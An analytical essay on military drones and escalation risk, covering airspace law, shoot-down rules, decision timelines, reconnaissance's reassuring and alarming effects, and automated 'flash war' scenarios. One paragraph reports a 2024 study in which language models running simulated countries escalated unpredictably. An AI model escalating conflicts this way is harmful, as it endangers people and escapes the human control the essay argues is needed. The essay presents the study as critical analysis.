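The Chicago Convention of 1944 forbids military aircraft to fly over another country without permission, and a separate article requires permission for pilotless aircraft. A state may therefore treat a foreign military drone over its territory as an intruder. But a 1984 amendment requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Governments adopted it to protect people after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner with 269 aboard. An officer who sees a small dot on radar may not know whether the drone belongs to an army or a hobbyist.

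Several governments have made it legally easier to shoot at drones. Japan relaxed its rules on firing at unmanned aircraft in 2023. In September 2025 Lithuania's parliament authorised the army to shoot down any drone that violates the country's airspace. A Romanian law from the same year allows the military to shoot down intruding drones in peacetime. In October 2025 Germany's government approved a bill to let the police shoot at dangerous drones. Germany's constitutional court had ruled in 2006 that the state may not shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers aboard, but that objection does not apply to drones with no one aboard.

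Even when pilots are allowed to shoot down a drone, doing so may not be sensible, because the missile may do more harm than a drone that is only filming. In September 2025, Romanian F-16 pilots followed a Russian drone for about 50 minutes and held fire because of the risk to people below. In Poland, a missile that a Polish jet fired at a drone reportedly damaged a house.

Officials have limited time to check an incoming drone before deciding whether to shoot it down. A drone that flies at 180 kilometres an hour reaches a city 60 kilometres inside the border in 20 minutes. If identification takes eight minutes and a minister's approval takes ten, the interceptor pilot has two minutes left to shoot it down over open ground. Letting a local commander decide could give the pilot more time, but the commander may not know that diplomats are already talking to the other side about a lost drone.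 Governments could let local commanders decide whether to shoot down drones heading for cities or bases, and keep decisions about slow reconnaissance flights near the border at a higher level.

Over international waters, a state has no right to shoot at a drone merely because it is conducting reconnaissance. War on the Rocks calls for new rules of the road to avoid accidental escalation. The most obvious step would be to extend the Incidents at Sea agreement's rules on distance and harassment to uncrewed aircraft. Russia and the United States could do this without agreeing on who was to blame in 2023.

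### When information reassures and when it alarms

Reconnaissance can also calm a crisis. Thomas Mahnken and colleagues, whom Lin-Greenberg discusses, call one version of this "deterrence by detection". If drones reveal that an opponent is preparing an attack, the defender can move forces in time, and the opponent may call off the attack. Drones can also show that none is coming.

Suppose a leader believes there is a 30 percent chance that a neighbour is preparing an attack. A drone would spot real preparations 80 percent of the time. If it flies over the neighbour's bases and finds nothing, his estimate should fall to about 8 percent. But suppose the neighbour shoots the drone down first. If a neighbour preparing an attack would shoot it down 90 percent of the time and a peaceful one 40 percent of the time, his estimate should rise to about 49 percent. The shootdown kills nobody, but it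 makes an attack look more likely and deprives the leader of images that might have reassured him.

Good reconnaissance can also alarm the side being watched, particularly if it relies on mobile missiles, whose launchers survive by moving and hiding. If drones can follow the launchers, that side may fear losing them and fire early.

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and its opponent could destroy ten of them in a surprise attack without drones, or 70 with drones. Suppose also that the country's leader considers an unnecessary war as bad as losing 210 launchers. He gains from firing first if *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × 210, where *p* is the chance that an attack is coming and *L* is the number of launchers he would lose by waiting. With ten launchers at risk, he should wait unless he is more than 95 percent sure that an attack is coming. With 70 at risk, the threshold drops to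 75 percent.

Drones put a commander under pressure to fire only if he believes they can find his launchers. Instead of firing, he can move the launchers more often, put out decoys or shoot down the drones, though an opponent may read shooting them down as preparation for war.

Elbit says its Hermes 900 drones helped find hidden launchers in Iran in June 2025, which suggests that drones can contribute to such a search. According to Iran International, the company says they also helped strike air defences, radars and ammunition depots. None of this shows that Iran fired any missile early because of the drones. Iran's salvos grew smaller as the war went on, but that could mean that Israel had destroyed launchers, crews were hiding, or commanders were saving missiles. Researchers would need Iranian orders or testimony showing that a commander launched because he expected to lose his missiles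 to establish a use-or-lose effect.

The war also began before the search that Elbit described, so it can't show whether drones would lead a country to start a war. The danger is greatest with nuclear missiles, because a leader who fires early can't undo the decision. A state that wants to reassure a nuclear-armed opponent could keep its drones away from the launch areas, but it would then see less of any real preparations to launch.

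### Could machines escalate by themselves?

Some analysts fear a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. Suppose a reconnaissance drone flies along a border at night, and the other side's defences jam it automatically. The drone's software classifies the jamming as an attack and calls in an armed drone, which fires at the jammer. The defenders' missile battery then fires back. By the time duty officers have alerted their generals, each side has a recording that seems to show the other attacked first.

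No publicly known crisis has followed this scenario. It requires both sides to let machines respond without human approval, and each machine to wrongly classify the other's response as grounds for escalation. If each automatic action has a 50 percent chance of provoking another, an exchange lasts two actions on average. At 90 percent, it lasts ten. If people then stop half of the responses, the average drops from ten to 1.8. People can therefore make a long exchange unlikely without catching every mistake, but they need to be able to intervene during it.

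The stock market provides evidence that automated systems can set off a spiral by reacting to each other. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs responded to one another's sales. An automatic five-second pause in futures trading helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered. Traders share an exchange that can halt all of them at once, but hostile armies have no equivalent. Many military systems also do not react to other machines, so the crash shows that a similar spiral is possible between armies but not that it is likely.

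In a wargame for a 2020 RAND study, Yuna Wong and colleagues had players respond to a crisis in East Asia where autonomous systems were widespread. The systems' speed led to unintended escalation in the game. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues let language models run simulated countries. All five models they tested escalated at times, in ways that were hard to predict. The first result depends partly on how RAND imagined future weapons would behave. The second comes from language models that are now several generations old. They were choosing national policy, so the result is little evidence of how a drone's detector or autopilot would behave.

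Reconnaissance systems do produce false alarms, however. In 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported several American missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had time to doubt the report and judged it false, finding it odd that an American attack would begin with so few missiles. A program connecting the warning system directly to a weapon would have rejected the alarm only if its designers had anticipated such a case.

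The war in Ukraine provides little evidence on automated escalation between states. Both sides use autonomous functions, but people still approve most attacks. The countries are already fighting, so an additional automatic shot doesn't start a war. Lin-Greenberg leaves open what will happen as drones become more autonomous. Greater autonomy could weaken the restraint he found if a government can't tell whether an aggressive manoeuvre was ordered or caused by a software error. It could also give both governments a face-saving explanation, provided they can talk before either responds.

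Automatic fire is much less necessary against a camera drone than against an incoming missile. In five seconds, a drone at 180 kilometres an hour travels 250 metres, while a missile at one kilometre a second travels five kilometres. A battery's crew usually has time to ask for approval before shooting at the drone. A commander who allows automatic fire only against missiles keeps most of the protection, and the battery won't fire at a stray reconnaissance drone without a person's approval.
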